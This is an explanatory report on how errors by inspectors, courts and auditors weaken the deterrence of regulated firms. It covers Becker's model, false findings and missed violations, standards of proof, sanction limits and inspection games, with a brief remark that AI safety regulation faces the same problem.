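# Deterring regulated firms when courts and auditors make mistakes

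## How enforcement is meant to deter, and where errors enter

Public enforcement of law is the use of inspectors, tax auditors, police and prosecutors to find and penalise people or companies that break legal rules. Regulators cannot watch every decision inside a company, so they announce a penalty, check some of the time, and count on deterrence, which means that companies keep the rule for fear of the penalty, to keep most of them compliant. Private lawsuits can deter too, and they are the main deterrent for broken contracts and ordinary accidents. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, attribute the difference to information, because when victims cannot tell who harmed them, as often happens with breaches of environmental and safety rules, public investigators may have to find out.

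Investigators, auditors and judges make mistakes, so some companies that followed the rule are penalized and some that broke it are not. A company considering a violation can take those odds into account, and a penalty that looks severe in the statute may be too weak to deter it.

Safety rules for artificial intelligence have the same problem. They often forbid taking certain risks, so someone has to judge a developer's conduct before any accident occurs, using tests and documents that specialists dispute. If errors in these judgments are common enough, the threat of a fine may not deter the developer.

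### One case from start to finish

Suppose the law requires a company that stores chemicals to use a sound tank, but a substandard one costs less. The company (the *regulated firm*) can comply or save money by violating the rule, and nobody outside the company sees which it chooses.

The *enforcer* is the agency, inspector or prosecutor that looks for violations and brings cases. Its budget is limited, so it visits only some sites. A violating firm that isn't visited keeps its gain, even though nobody has misjudged anything. On a visit, the inspector collects evidence such as a pressure reading, a maintenance log or an interview with the foreman. This evidence usually indicates correctly whether the firm is complying, but a faulty gauge can make a sound tank look defective, and a crew can patch a bad tank the night before the visit.

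The enforcer then decides whether the case is worth pursuing. Kaplow (2013), in *Multistage Adjudication*, analyses legal proceedings as a series of such decisions. At each one, an official either drops the case or lets it continue. Continuing usually costs more money and brings in more information. Only cases that pass every stage reach a final judgment on liability, and in American agencies few do. *The Rediscovered Stages of Agency Adjudication* (2022) describes investigations, inspections and conferences as early, informal stages that dispose of the vast majority of cases.

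If a case survives, the *adjudicator* (the court, auditor or official with the final word) decides whether a violation occurred. If the adjudicator finds a violation, a sanction follows, such as a fine.

The adjudicator can make two kinds of error. In a *false finding*, the adjudicator finds a compliant firm in violation (a type I error, with rate α). In a *missed violation*, the adjudicator clears a firm that did violate (a type II error, with rate β). As in Polinsky and Shavell, both rates apply only to firms that the enforcer has already picked out, so β excludes violators that no inspector visited. A violator gains as much from escaping inspection as from a wrong acquittal, but hiring more inspectors only helps with the first problem. Reducing wrong acquittals requires better evidence or better judgement.

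Either mistake can start well before the final decision. The faulty gauge may lead an honest adjudicator to make a false finding, and the patched tank may lead one to miss a violation. An enforcer who drops a good case also lets a violator go, while one who pursues weak cases imposes costs on compliant firms and exposes them to a false finding. Kaplow describes the same problem in American civil suits. Blameless defendants face high costs if judges let weak claims proceed, but good claims fail if judges demand proof at the outset, because the proof is often in the defendant's own files. A safety regulator often has the same difficulty, since the firm knows far more about its tank than the inspector does.

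The room for error depends on what the adjudicator has to decide. Polinsky and Shavell contrast a penalty for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a penalty for the spill when the tank ruptures. After a spill, a court that holds the owner liable regardless of fault need only measure the harm. To penalise the storage itself, the court must decide what makes a tank acceptable and whether this one was. Regulators still have good reason to penalise the act, because the harm from a spill may exceed everything the firm owns. A penalty for the act can be smaller and deter just as well, since it only has to match the harm multiplied by its probability. Rules against taking prohibited risks also penalise the act, so they depend heavily on the adjudicator's judgement.

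### Gain against expected sanction

Jeremy Bentham worked out much of the economics of deterrence in 1789, and economists then mostly left it alone until the 1960s. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, revived it with a plain assumption about motive: a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. He meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. In his notation the expected utility of an offence is

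EU = p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y),

where Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms, p the probability of conviction, and U a function that turns money into satisfaction. A firm that cares only about average profit (economists call it risk neutral) can drop U. It compares its gain from violating, g, with the *expected sanction*, p times f, and violates when g is larger.

In Becker's formula, probability and severity are substitutes. If the chance of conviction is halved and the fine is doubled, a risk-neutral firm faces the same expected sanction. Since inspectors cost money and a fine is only a transfer, the cheapest policy seems to be a very large fine and very few inspections. Polinsky and Shavell give this as the standard result for risk-neutral offenders, with the offender's wealth as the practical limit on the fine. They also describe a reason to set the fine below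 that limit: people who dislike risk suffer from a small chance of ruin, and their suffering counts as a harm.

Becker did not think the approach required offenders to have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly. The assumption that offenders respond to expected penalties is probably easier to accept for a company with accountants than for a burglar. But a company is made up of many people, and the manager who picks the tank may not pay the fine. Most of the theory treats the firm as a single decision-maker.

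Becker's model accounts for only one of the two kinds of error. His p is the share of all offences that end in conviction, so it reflects missed violations as well as offences nobody noticed. False findings are absent because only convicted offenders are punished in his model. He comes closest to including them in a catch-all variable that covers the frequency of "nuisance arrests", and in a footnote remarking that one could add arrests and trials that do not end in conviction. Later economists added false findings to the model and found that they also weaken deterrence. This result is less obvious than the one for missed violations and is the subject of the next section.

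A single invented example will carry the arithmetic from here on. All sums are in millions.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Profit from lawful operation | 15 |
| Extra profit from violating | 10 |
| Sanction after a finding of violation | 40 |
| False-finding rate, α | 0.05 |
| Missed-violation rate, β | 0.30 |

Suppose first that every firm comes before the adjudicator, who makes no errors, so α and β are both zero. A compliant firm keeps 15, while a violating firm earns 25, pays 40 and ends with a loss of 15. Complying is better by 30, so the enforcer could deter violations while inspecting fewer firms. If it checks firms at random with probability p and still never errs, a violating firm expects 25 − 40p, which is less than 15 whenever p is above one quarter.

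The question here is whether the threat of punishment will stop firms from taking a risk that the regulator has already judged unacceptable. This is narrower than asking what policy is best. Becker asked the broader question of how many offences a society should tolerate, given what it costs to prevent them, and in his framework some violations benefit the violator more than they harm everyone else.

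### How sure the adjudicator must be

The *standard of proof* is how probable a violation must be before the adjudicator finds against the firm. Chief Justice Burger (1979), in *Addington v. Texas*, set out the three levels that American courts use. Ordinary civil disputes over money require a preponderance of the evidence, which most lawyers read as "more likely than not". Criminal convictions require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, applies in cases such as fraud or deportation, where the defendant stands to lose more than money.

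*Addington* concerned a man whom Texas wanted to confine indefinitely in a mental hospital, but the Court's reasoning carries over fairly well to technical regulation. The Court found that the preponderance standard put too much of the risk of error on the patient. But psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and requiring it to do so could have blocked confinement even for people who badly needed treatment. The Court therefore chose the middle standard. Burger admitted that no study had directly tested how jurors understand the three standards, so we don't know how much changing a statute's wording would move α or β.

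With the evidence held fixed, a stricter standard lowers α and raises β. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, complains that lawyers have given surprisingly little thought to how strict the standard should be. A doctor deciding whether to operate weighs the benefit to people who have the disease against the harm to those who don't, rather than asking only whether the disease is more likely than not. Kaplow wants courts to decide liability in the same way, by weighing deterrence against *chilling*, the loss of useful activity when people fear that a court will punish them for something harmless, as when doctors turn away high-risk patients. He also warns that a stricter standard can, in plausible settings, increase the number of false convictions, because that number depends on how many innocent people come before the court as well as on the error rate for each.

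The rate α is how often compliant firms produce evidence bad enough to condemn them. The standard of proof is how confident an adjudicator must be, after seeing the evidence, that a firm committed a violation. An adjudicator's confidence depends partly on how common violations are, so a 95 per cent standard does not imply a false-finding rate of 5 per cent.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

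Enforcers and adjudicators are people with budgets and careers, though this report has so far treated them as mechanisms with known error rates. A firm may therefore wonder whether they will do what they have announced. A *credible threat* is one that the party making it would want to carry out if the occasion arose.

Suppose an agency announces that it will prosecute any violation. The firm's numbers are the same as in the table, there are no errors, and a prosecution costs the agency 3. The agency decides whether to prosecute after the violation has happened, when prosecuting would bring it no benefit. The firm gets 15 if it complies, 25 if it violates and the agency backs down, and −15 if it violates and the agency prosecutes.

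Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no party gains by departing alone. Mäler's *Award ceremony speech*, which presented the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, adds that each player must have correct expectations about what the others will do. In one equilibrium of the game, the firm violates and the agency lets it go, because the firm would lose 10 by complying and the agency would lose 3 by prosecuting. In another, the firm complies because the agency plans to prosecute, and the firm would lose 30 by violating. The agency gains nothing by changing its plan, but only because the firm complies and the plan is never carried out.

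The equilibrium with compliance rests on an empty threat, although it looks like successful deterrence. If the firm did violate, the agency would save 3 by doing nothing, so a firm that understood this would violate. An *equilibrium refinement* is an extra test that discards Nash equilibria resting on such implausible behaviour. Mäler credits Selten with the refinements that remove empty threats. One of them, *trembling-hand perfect equilibrium*, keeps only equilibria that survive when every player makes some wrong moves with vanishingly small probability. Real firms make mistakes far more often than that. A *lapse* is a violation by a firm that meant to comply, and ε is the lapse rate.

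An agency can make its threat credible through *commitment*, which means binding itself in advance to a policy even if it would later prefer not to follow it. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) made the idea famous. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Schelling compares it to burning one's bridges, because a party can gain by removing its own options. A regulator might be bound by a statute that obliges it to prosecute, or by a budget that it can spend only on prosecution.

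Some games have no equilibrium in which every player acts predictably. One example is the *inspection game*, in which an agency decides whether to pay for an inspection while a firm decides whether to violate the rules. If the agency always inspects, the firm complies and the inspections are wasted money. If the agency therefore stops, the firm violates, and inspecting becomes worthwhile again. The game does have an equilibrium in *mixed strategies*, where players choose between actions at random with fixed probabilities, as a tax office does with random audits. *Game Theory in Defence Applications* gives the general result that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one Nash equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed.

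### Models, laboratories and real firms

A model can show exactly what follows from its assumptions, such as how much deterrence is left if α doubles and nothing else changes, but not whether firms reason that way. Laboratory experiments provide more direct evidence of how people respond to errors, because the experimenter sets the error rates, tells participants what they are, and observes who breaks the rule. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) used this approach to test the standard theory's prediction that convicting an innocent person reduces deterrence as much as acquitting a guilty one. However, participants usually play for small sums and have no legal department to consult, so their behavior may differ from that of firms.

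Field studies cover real firms and real penalties, but they usually lack an independent record of which firms truly violated the rules. Without one, researchers can estimate α and β only indirectly. Inspectors also tend to visit plants where they expect violations, so a high violation count at a heavily inspected plant is poor evidence about whether inspection deters.

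## Deterrence when error rates are fixed

The simplest theory treats the error rates α and β as fixed. The firm knows how often the adjudicator errs and can change its odds of being sanctioned only by complying or violating. This model of a court is crude, but it determines how large a sanction must be to deter violations and how large it can get before it does damage.

### The smallest sanction that deters

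Write L for the profit from lawful operation, g for the extra profit from violating and s for the sanction, and suppose again that every firm comes before the adjudicator. A compliant firm pays the sanction with probability α, so it expects L − αs. A violating firm pays unless the adjudicator misses the violation, so it expects L + g − (1 − β)s. A risk-neutral firm complies when the first amount is larger, which happens when

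s > g / (1 − α − β).

Lawful profit cancels out, so a rich business and a marginal one face the same choice between complying and violating. The denominator is the violator's chance of a sanction, 1 − β, minus the compliant firm's chance, α. In the running example that is 0.70 − 0.05 = 0.65, so the sanction must exceed 10/0.65, or about 15.4. If the adjudicator never erred, any sanction above 10 would deter violations. The example's sanction of 40 is well above both thresholds, and under it a compliant firm expects to earn 13 while a violating firm expects to lose 3.

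If α and β add up to 1, a violator is no more likely to pay than a compliant firm, so no sanction deters violations, however large. The required sanction rises very fast as the sum approaches 1, reaching 100 when both error rates are 0.45.

If the enforcer inspects only a random share p of firms, the required sanction becomes g / [p(1 − α − β)]. With the sanction fixed at 40, the enforcer has to inspect more than 38 per cent of firms to deter violations, about half as many again as the quarter that was enough without errors.

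### Two errors with the same effect

Missed violations weaken deterrence, and so do false findings of violation, because a firm that may be fined even if it complies has less to lose by breaking the rules. *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014) traces how economists reached this conclusion. J. R. Harris added wrongful convictions to Becker's model in 1970, and Ivan Png showed in 1986 that they reduce deterrence.

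Png's stronger result is that the two errors weaken deterrence equally. Only their sum appears in the condition, so adding ten percentage points to either α or β raises the minimum sanction in the example from 15.4 to 18.2. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives an example in dollars. If offenders face a 50 per cent chance of a $50 fine, the fine deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the offence. If innocent people also face a 10 per cent chance of the fine, the threshold drops to $20.

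Raising the rate of false findings (α) weakens deterrence as much as raising the rate of missed violations (β) by the same amount. Economists often say, a little loosely, that convicting one more innocent person is as bad for deterrence as acquitting one more guilty person. If 90 out of 100 firms comply, one extra false finding raises α by about one percentage point, while one extra missed violation raises β by ten. Where violators are rare, each wrongly cleared violator therefore harms deterrence far more than each wrongly penalised firm.

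The equality also depends on risk neutrality. Rizzolli and Stanca prove that for anyone who dislikes risk, a false finding weakens deterrence more than a missed violation does. Losing a given sum hurts more when one has less, and the innocent firm has less because it never collected the gain from violating. Suppose a firm has nothing beyond the year's profit, its satisfaction is the square root of its money, and the sanction is 15. The sanction takes a compliant firm from 15 to 0, which lowers its satisfaction by 3.87, and a violating firm from 25 to 10, which lowers its satisfaction by 1.84. Raising α by a percentage point therefore weakens deterrence about twice as much as raising β by a point.

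It is unclear how much this matters for companies. One firm's fine barely affects a shareholder with a hundred stocks, but it matters a lot to an owner-manager or an executive who would lose her job over it. Rizzolli and Stanca add two psychological reasons for the same asymmetry, which they then tested in the laboratory. People feel losses more sharply than equal gains, and they may resent unjust punishment in itself.

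### Convicting the wrong party

Png assumes that only the innocent risk a false finding. Lando (2004, published 2006) objects in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that this is often untrue. A man who robs a bank can still go to prison for a robbery somebody else committed, so turning to crime doesn't remove his risk of wrongful conviction.

Lando distinguishes two kinds of mistake. In a *mistake of identity*, the court convicts the wrong person of an offence that really happened. In a *mistake of act*, it is wrong about what the defendant did. With speeding fines, a clerk who misreads a number plate can cause the first, and a radar gun that misreads the speed can cause the second. Let δ be the chance of paying for another driver's speeding. A driver who speeds expects to pay (1 − β)s + δs, and one who doesn't expects to pay δs. The difference is (1 − β)s whatever the value of δ,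 so misread plates don't change the incentive to drive slowly.

Garoupa and Rizzolli replied that Lando had overlooked the actual offender, who goes free when the court convicts the wrong person for an offence that really happened. In their dollar example, a 10 per cent rate of identity mistakes lowers the offender's chance of a correct conviction from 50 to, say, 40 per cent, and the threshold falls to $20 again. They conclude that wrongful convictions reduce deterrence except under special assumptions.

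The reply is right that convicting the wrong person can let the real offender escape, but Lando had already considered this effect and thought it small. He made a deliberately generous estimate, assuming that wrongful convictions amount to a tenth of all offences and that in 30 per cent of those cases the police would otherwise have caught the real offender. Eliminating every wrongful conviction would then raise the chance of punishment by three percentage points. Garoupa and Rizzolli get a larger effect because they match each wrongful conviction to one wrongful acquittal, which leaves out the many crimes for which nobody is ever convicted. Neither side has data on how often a wrongful conviction lets the culprit escape. Lando and Mungan (2018), in *The effect of type-1 error on deterrence*, still hold that identity mistakes do not in themselves lower deterrence. But *Wrongful Convictions,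 Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* gives a separate reason why they might. The stigma of a criminal record is part of the punishment, and it weakens when courts often convict the wrong people.

The dispute matters less for regulated firms because regulators usually know who owns a tank and need to determine whether it is sound. An error about its soundness is a mistake of act. Garoupa and Rizzolli also illustrate such mistakes with regulatory examples, in which a shrewd investment is mistaken for insider trading and ordinary market prices for collusion. Lando accepts Png's result for mistakes of act when the only choice is whether to comply. Regulators are sometimes unsure who is responsible, as when a pollutant is found in a river below several factories, but the error-adjusted condition applies unchanged to most inspections.

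Lando and Mungan make a different point that does apply to firms. Courts can err only in cases that reach them, and compliant and violating firms may not reach them equally often. Suppose the regulator acts only after a spill, and that a substandard tank ruptures with probability 0.10 and a sound one with probability 0.01. The adjudicator then decides whether the tank met the standard, with the same error rates as before. Violating raises the expected sanction by (0.10 × 0.70 − 0.01 × 0.05)s, or 0.0695s, so the sanction must exceed about 144 to deter violations. Ten more percentage points of missed violations would raise that to 168, while ten more points of false findings would raise it only to 146, because compliant firms seldom have spills and so seldom reach the court.

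An enforcer who visits firms before anything has gone wrong loses this protection, unless she is good at picking suspicious sites. Rules that prohibit certain risks usually require such visits, so false findings matter more under these rules than under liability for accidents.

### The largest sanction lawful firms can bear

Nothing so far prevents a regulator with an unreliable adjudicator from simply raising the fine. The condition for deterrence sets a minimum and no maximum. But a compliant firm pays the fine too, with probability α, and it has the further option of closing down. It will leave the business once αs exceeds L, which puts a ceiling on the sanction:

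s < L / α.

In the example, the ceiling is 15/0.05 = 300. Any sanction between 15.4 and 300 makes firms comply and lets them stay in business. This range is wide enough that a regulator who knew the error rates only roughly could still choose a sanction within it.

With both error rates at 0.30, the minimum rises to 10/0.40 = 25 and the ceiling falls to 15/0.30 = 50. The original sanction of 40 is still within this range, but a compliant firm now expects to keep only 3 of its 15 profit. When both error rates reach 0.375, the minimum and the ceiling meet at 40. Above that rate, no sanction can deter violations without leaving compliant firms with an expected loss.

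Slightly beyond that point, the sanction perversely closes compliant firms and leaves violators open. If both error rates are 0.40 and the sanction stays at 40, a compliant firm expects a loss of 1 (15 − 16) and a violating firm expects a profit of 1 (25 − 24). Violators close too once the sanction exceeds about 41.7.

The ceiling also differs from firm to firm, though the minimum does not. At the example's original error rates, a sanction of 40 costs a compliant firm 2 on average. A firm that makes 15 can absorb that, but one that makes 1.5 cannot. If a flat fine applies to a whole industry, small and new firms will probably leave first, however carefully they operate.

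Lando reports that Png thought of these errors as a tax on entering the activity. One remedy, named in the title of Png's article "Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error", is a subsidy. If the regulator paid every operating firm 2, compliant firms would be as well off as they would be without errors. Violators would receive the payment too, so the gap between complying and violating would not change. The regulator would need to know α to set the payment, and would have to persuade a legislature to subsidise the firms it regulates.

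More accurate adjudication is a less awkward remedy. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability*, study why reducing error is worth paying for and how it changes the best probability and size of sanctions. Rizzolli and Stanca take from that work the point that errors discourage useful activity. In the running example, the benefits of accuracy go beyond deterrence. Halving both error rates, to 0.025 and 0.15, lowers the minimum sanction from 15.4 to 12.1 and doubles the ceiling to 600. At a sanction of 40, the enforcer could also cut inspections from 38 per cent of firms to about 30. Raising the fine leaves the ceiling unchanged and brings every compliant firm closer to it.

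An empty industry isn't always bad. Lando and Mungan argue that false findings may reduce activity that society would be better off without, and they doubt that the loss of useful activity is common enough to explain why criminal courts everywhere demand such strong proof. Society may be better off without a tank in the middle of a town, for example, even if the tank is sound. But a regulator who believes this could limit licences or ban the activity outright, which would reduce it without penalising firms at random.

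### Vague standards and partial compliance

Real firms can usually comply a little more or a little less, and they often don't know exactly what the law demands. Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, describes the typical case, the rule of negligence. An injurer must take proper care, but the rule doesn't specify what that involves, so a judge or jury decides afterwards.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, an analysis that appeared in a journal the following year, work out what such vagueness does to a risk-neutral firm. Their example is a railway whose engines throw sparks into farmers' fields. Let x be the amount of risk the railway takes, B(x) its benefit from taking it and H(x) the expected harm to others. Society does best at the level x*, where a little more risk adds as much to harm as to benefit. The railway doesn't know where the court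 will draw the line. It knows only F(x), the chance that the court will find risk level x too high, in which case it pays for all the harm. Its expected payoff is B(x) − F(x)H(x), and if it starts from x* and takes slightly more risk, that payoff changes at the rate

[1 − F(x*)]H′(x*) − F′(x*)H(x*),

where the primes denote rates of change.

The positive term is extra harm that the railway probably won't have to pay for, which gives it a reason to take too much risk. The negative term is the increased chance of having to pay for everything, including harm that even a careful railway would have caused, which gives it a reason to be too careful. Vagueness can therefore lead to too little care or too much, depending on which term is larger.

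The tank example shows both results with a fixed fine of 40. Suppose an extra-thick tank costs a firm 1 more than a sound one and cuts its chance of a false finding from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The expected fine falls by 1.6, so the firm buys the thicker tank even if the extra steel protects nobody. Now suppose the adjudicator is much more erratic, and finds against a sound tank 30 per cent of the time and a slightly thin one 35 per cent of the time. The thin tank costs 3 less and adds only 2 to the expected fine, so the firm buys it.

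Deterrence depends on how much a little more care lowers the firm's chance of a fine, and the overall chance of a fine is a poor guide to that. Calfee and Craswell use this point to correct an old rule of thumb, which multiplies the penalty by one over the probability of punishment. If an offender has a one in four chance of being caught, the rule quadruples the fine. They show that, for a constant fine, the rule gives the right answer only when the choice is between two options. For finer choices, the right fine is H′(x*)/F′(x*), the extra harm from a bit more risk divided by the extra chance of punishment. The right multiplier may even be less than one where firms already have reason to be overcautious under a rule that charges them for all the harm.

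Lando adopts this analysis as a second limit on Png's result. A false finding weakens deterrence when the firm can only comply or violate, but it may strengthen deterrence when the firm can take more care than the law requires. He also notes that the researchers who studied this second, continuous case thought excessive care was the more likely outcome.

Calfee and Craswell examine a rule under which the court's errors are evenly spread around the right standard, and find that firms still take too much care or too little. Too little care is most likely when the right level of risk is close to zero, as it may be for dangerous technology. At that level a firm expects to cause little harm, so it gains little by reducing its chance of having to pay for that harm. Tightening the standard normally makes firms more careful, but Calfee and Craswell find conditions under which it makes a careless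 firm even less careful. The firm may be so far from meeting the new standard that a small improvement hardly changes its chance of being held liable.

Deterrence also depends on the size of the fine for a firm just over the legal limit. If firms pay only for the harm beyond the limit, that fine is close to zero, and they have little reason to worry about crossing by accident. Calfee and Craswell find that uncertainty under this rule can only lead to too little care. A substantial minimum fine would correct this, but it would also fall on compliant firms that the adjudicator misjudges, which brings back the ceiling.

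### What a stricter standard of proof costs

An agency that worries about false findings can adopt a stricter standard of proof, but it will miss more violations. The rates below are invented, except for those from the running example. The gain from violating is still 10, and the lawful profit is 15.

| Standard of proof | α | β | Minimum sanction that deters | Ceiling for lawful firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
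| Very lenient | 0.60 | 0.02 | 26.3 | 25 |
| Lenient | 0.20 | 0.10 | 14.3 | 75 |
| Running example | 0.05 | 0.30 | 15.4 | 300 |
| Strict | 0.01 | 0.60 | 25.6 | 1,500 |

Under the very lenient standard, the adjudicator catches nearly every violator, but no sanction works because lawful firms leave before the fine is large enough to deter. The strict standard nearly eliminates false findings but requires a sanction of 25.6, two-thirds larger than in the running example, so it is useful only if the regulator can impose that much. If the statute limits the sanction to 20, the strict standard does not deter violations, but the two middle standards still do.

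Taking ten points off α and adding ten to β would leave the minimum unchanged and raise the ceiling. This is a decent argument for favouring the accused even when the only goal is to make firms comply. The argument no longer holds when each point taken off α adds several points to β, as in the step from the running example to the strict standard, which takes four points off α and adds thirty to β.

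Better evidence can lower both error rates, as Rizzolli and Stanca point out for forensic technology, and it also changes the trade-off between them. Mungan, Obidzinski and Oytana (2020), in *Accuracy and Preferences for Legal Error*, show that greater accuracy and greater tolerance of false findings each make the other less effective at catching more violators, so a regulator with good tests gains less from accepting weaker proof. Obidzinski and Oytana (2016), in *How does the probability of convicting the wrong person affect the standard*, find that when the offender's identity is in doubt, a higher standard of proof still lowers deterrence but has the added advantage of making it harder to convict an innocent person in the offender's place.

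A regulator can also vary the penalty with the strength of the evidence. Teichman (2017), in *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt*, argues that criminal law already does this through lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences. Siegel and Strulovici (2019), in *The Economic Case for Probability-Based Sentencing*, start from the best possible system with two verdicts and split "guilty" into two, with a lighter sentence where the evidence is weaker. They prove that some such split makes society better off without raising anyone's sentence or chance of conviction. Their analysis concerns criminal trials, but a regulator could similarly impose a modest fine for a doubtful pressure test and the full fine for a forged maintenance log.

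### Fines larger than the firm

The calculation so far assumes that firms can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyses what happens when they can't. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and then spend too little on running it safely.

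Errors make the problem worse. Suppose the firm in the running example pays its profits out to its owners as they come in and keeps only 12 in assets that a court could seize. An adjudicator who never erred could deter it, because 12 is more than the gain of 10. With α at 0.05 and β at 0.30, the minimum sanction that deters is 15.4, so no fine will work, because the court cannot collect more than 12. Mistakes in adjudication are the only reason that fines cannot deter firms with between 10 and 15.4 to lose. Many more firms could not pay the sanction of about 144 needed to deter a violation that is punished only after a spill.

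Shavell finds the problem milder under a negligence rule than under strict liability, where the injurer pays for any harm regardless of fault. Proper care removes liability altogether under negligence, but only makes an accident less likely under strict liability. A negligence rule therefore gives an injurer a strong reason to take proper care even when its assets fall somewhat short of the harm it might cause. This assumes that courts recognise proper care. If they sometimes find careful injurers negligent, compliance no longer reduces the chance of a penalty to zero, and the negligence rule loses some of its advantage.

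Legislators can require firms to hold a minimum amount of assets or to carry liability insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that either requirement may improve decisions about risk, but also shuts out some firms with few assets that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance helps most when the insurer can observe how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise, the firm has less reason to be careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. An insurer that inspects the firm can misjudge how careful it is, just as a regulator's inspector can.

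## Deterrence when inspectors and courts decide for themselves

The formula for the smallest sanction that deters treats the inspection rate and both error rates as constants. In practice, an enforcer decides how many sites to visit and a court decides how much evidence is enough, and both can change these decisions when firms change their behaviour. If a legislature doubles a fine, inspectors may respond by making fewer visits.

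### An enforcer who counts the cost of a visit

We return to the running example, with α set to zero for now so that a compliant firm never pays. An inspection costs the enforcer 2. If she proves a violation, she gains 20, which can represent a promotion, a bigger budget or the harm she prevents. When she inspects a violating firm, she proves the violation with probability 0.7. The firm and the enforcer choose at the same time. In each cell below, the firm's payoff comes first.

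| | Enforcer inspects | Enforcer stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 15, −2 | 15, 0 |
| Firm violates | −3, 12 | 25, 0 |

The −3 is 25 minus an expected sanction of 28, and the 12 is an expected reward of 14 minus the visit's cost of 2.

Neither side can afford to be predictable here, so the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. Each side's odds must leave the other side with no preference between its two options. Let v be the share of firms that violate and q the share that the enforcer inspects. A firm gains 10 by violating and expects to pay 28q for it, so it has no preference when q is 10/28, or 35.7 per cent. The enforcer spends 2 on a visit and expects to gain 14v from it, so she has no preference when v is 2/14, or 14.3 per cent. With c for the cost of an inspection and r for the reward, the general solution is

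q = g / [(1 − β)s] and v = c / [(1 − β)r].

The sanction s appears only in the formula for the inspection rate, q. Doubling s from 40 to 80 halves q from 35.7 to 17.9 per cent and leaves the violation rate at 14.3 per cent. Firms may well become more careful when the sanction first goes up, but the enforcer then proves fewer violations per visit. Inspecting is no longer worthwhile, so she cuts visits until violating is as attractive as before.

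If the sanction is below 10/0.7, a little over 14, violating pays even for a firm that expects an inspection, so every firm violates. Once the sanction passes that point, the violation rate falls to 14.3 per cent, and further increases do not change it.

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, uses this result to attack Becker's whole approach. He compares a person deciding whether to go out when it might rain with a driver deciding whether to speed when police might be nearby. The chance of rain doesn't depend on how many people go out, but the police have little reason to watch a road where nobody speeds. He calls treating the police like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint. He applies the argument to regulated industries and concludes that fines do not affect how often firms violate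 in equilibrium. Paying people to obey the law fails for the same reason, because the police respond to better behaviour by enforcing less.

His advice to a government that wants fewer violations is to change the enforcer's payoffs. In the running example, halving the cost of an inspection or doubling the reward cuts violations to 7.1 per cent. Better detection reduces both violations and inspections. If inspections caught 90 per cent of violators instead of 70, violations would fall to 11.1 per cent and the enforcer would need to visit only 27.8 per cent of firms.

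Tsebelis also cites a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too poor to confirm that penalties deter. He calls this indirect support, but it is weak because poor evidence is equally compatible with a moderate effect.

### Ways out of the paradox

The paradox describes behaviour after everyone has adjusted. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may reduce violations until the police notice and enforce less. If an agency reviews its inspection programme only every few years, that reduction could last a long time.

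The enforcer's ability to inspect as many firms as she likes also matters. Suppose her budget covers only 20 per cent of them. At a sanction of 40, a violating firm expects to pay 5.6 for a gain of 10, so every firm violates even though she inspects as many as she can. Doubling the sanction raises the expected payment at that inspection rate to 11.2, which exceeds the gain, and violations fall from 100 per cent to 14.3 per cent. A higher fine can therefore greatly reduce violations when an agency is short of staff.

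The enforcer's reward matters too. In the inspection game of *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the inspector collects the fine, so a higher fine makes inspecting more worthwhile, and both violations and inspections decline. If the enforcer in the running example kept the fine in place of her fixed reward, violations would be 7.1 per cent at a sanction of 40 and 3.6 per cent at 80. An enforcer who keeps the fines also has a motive to bring weak cases, but this does no harm in a model without false findings. In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), innocent people can be punished too. Police officers divide a budget between patrolling property and investigating, and investigation makes it more likely that thieves are punished and honest producers are not. The effect of the officers' rewards therefore depends on which of the two activities they encourage.

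Two early critics thought the game was too simple. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, William Bianco objects that police and public meet repeatedly, and Peter Ordeshook objects that a two-player game leaves out too many people. Researchers have since modeled both repeated encounters and additional players.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates populations such as 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. People copy others in their group who did better, rather than calculating an equilibrium. In an infinitely large population, crime would cycle forever around the equilibrium rate, and its average over a cycle would equal that rate whatever the penalty. In a finite population, when crime falls close to zero, chance can remove the last offender,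 and crime then ends because there is nobody left to copy. High penalties usually eliminate crime this way because they make the cycles come very close to zero. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also eliminate it, because all the inspectors end up inspecting and crime then dies out. Crime is most likely to take over at intermediate penalties.

This result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Crime stays at zero only because people in the model cannot think of an offence unless someone else is committing it, whereas real firms can. When inspectors are extremely scarce compared with citizens, which is closer to the position of many regulators, the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start and no longer on the penalty. Oddly, crime takes over if it starts out rare, because the inspectors give up before it spreads.

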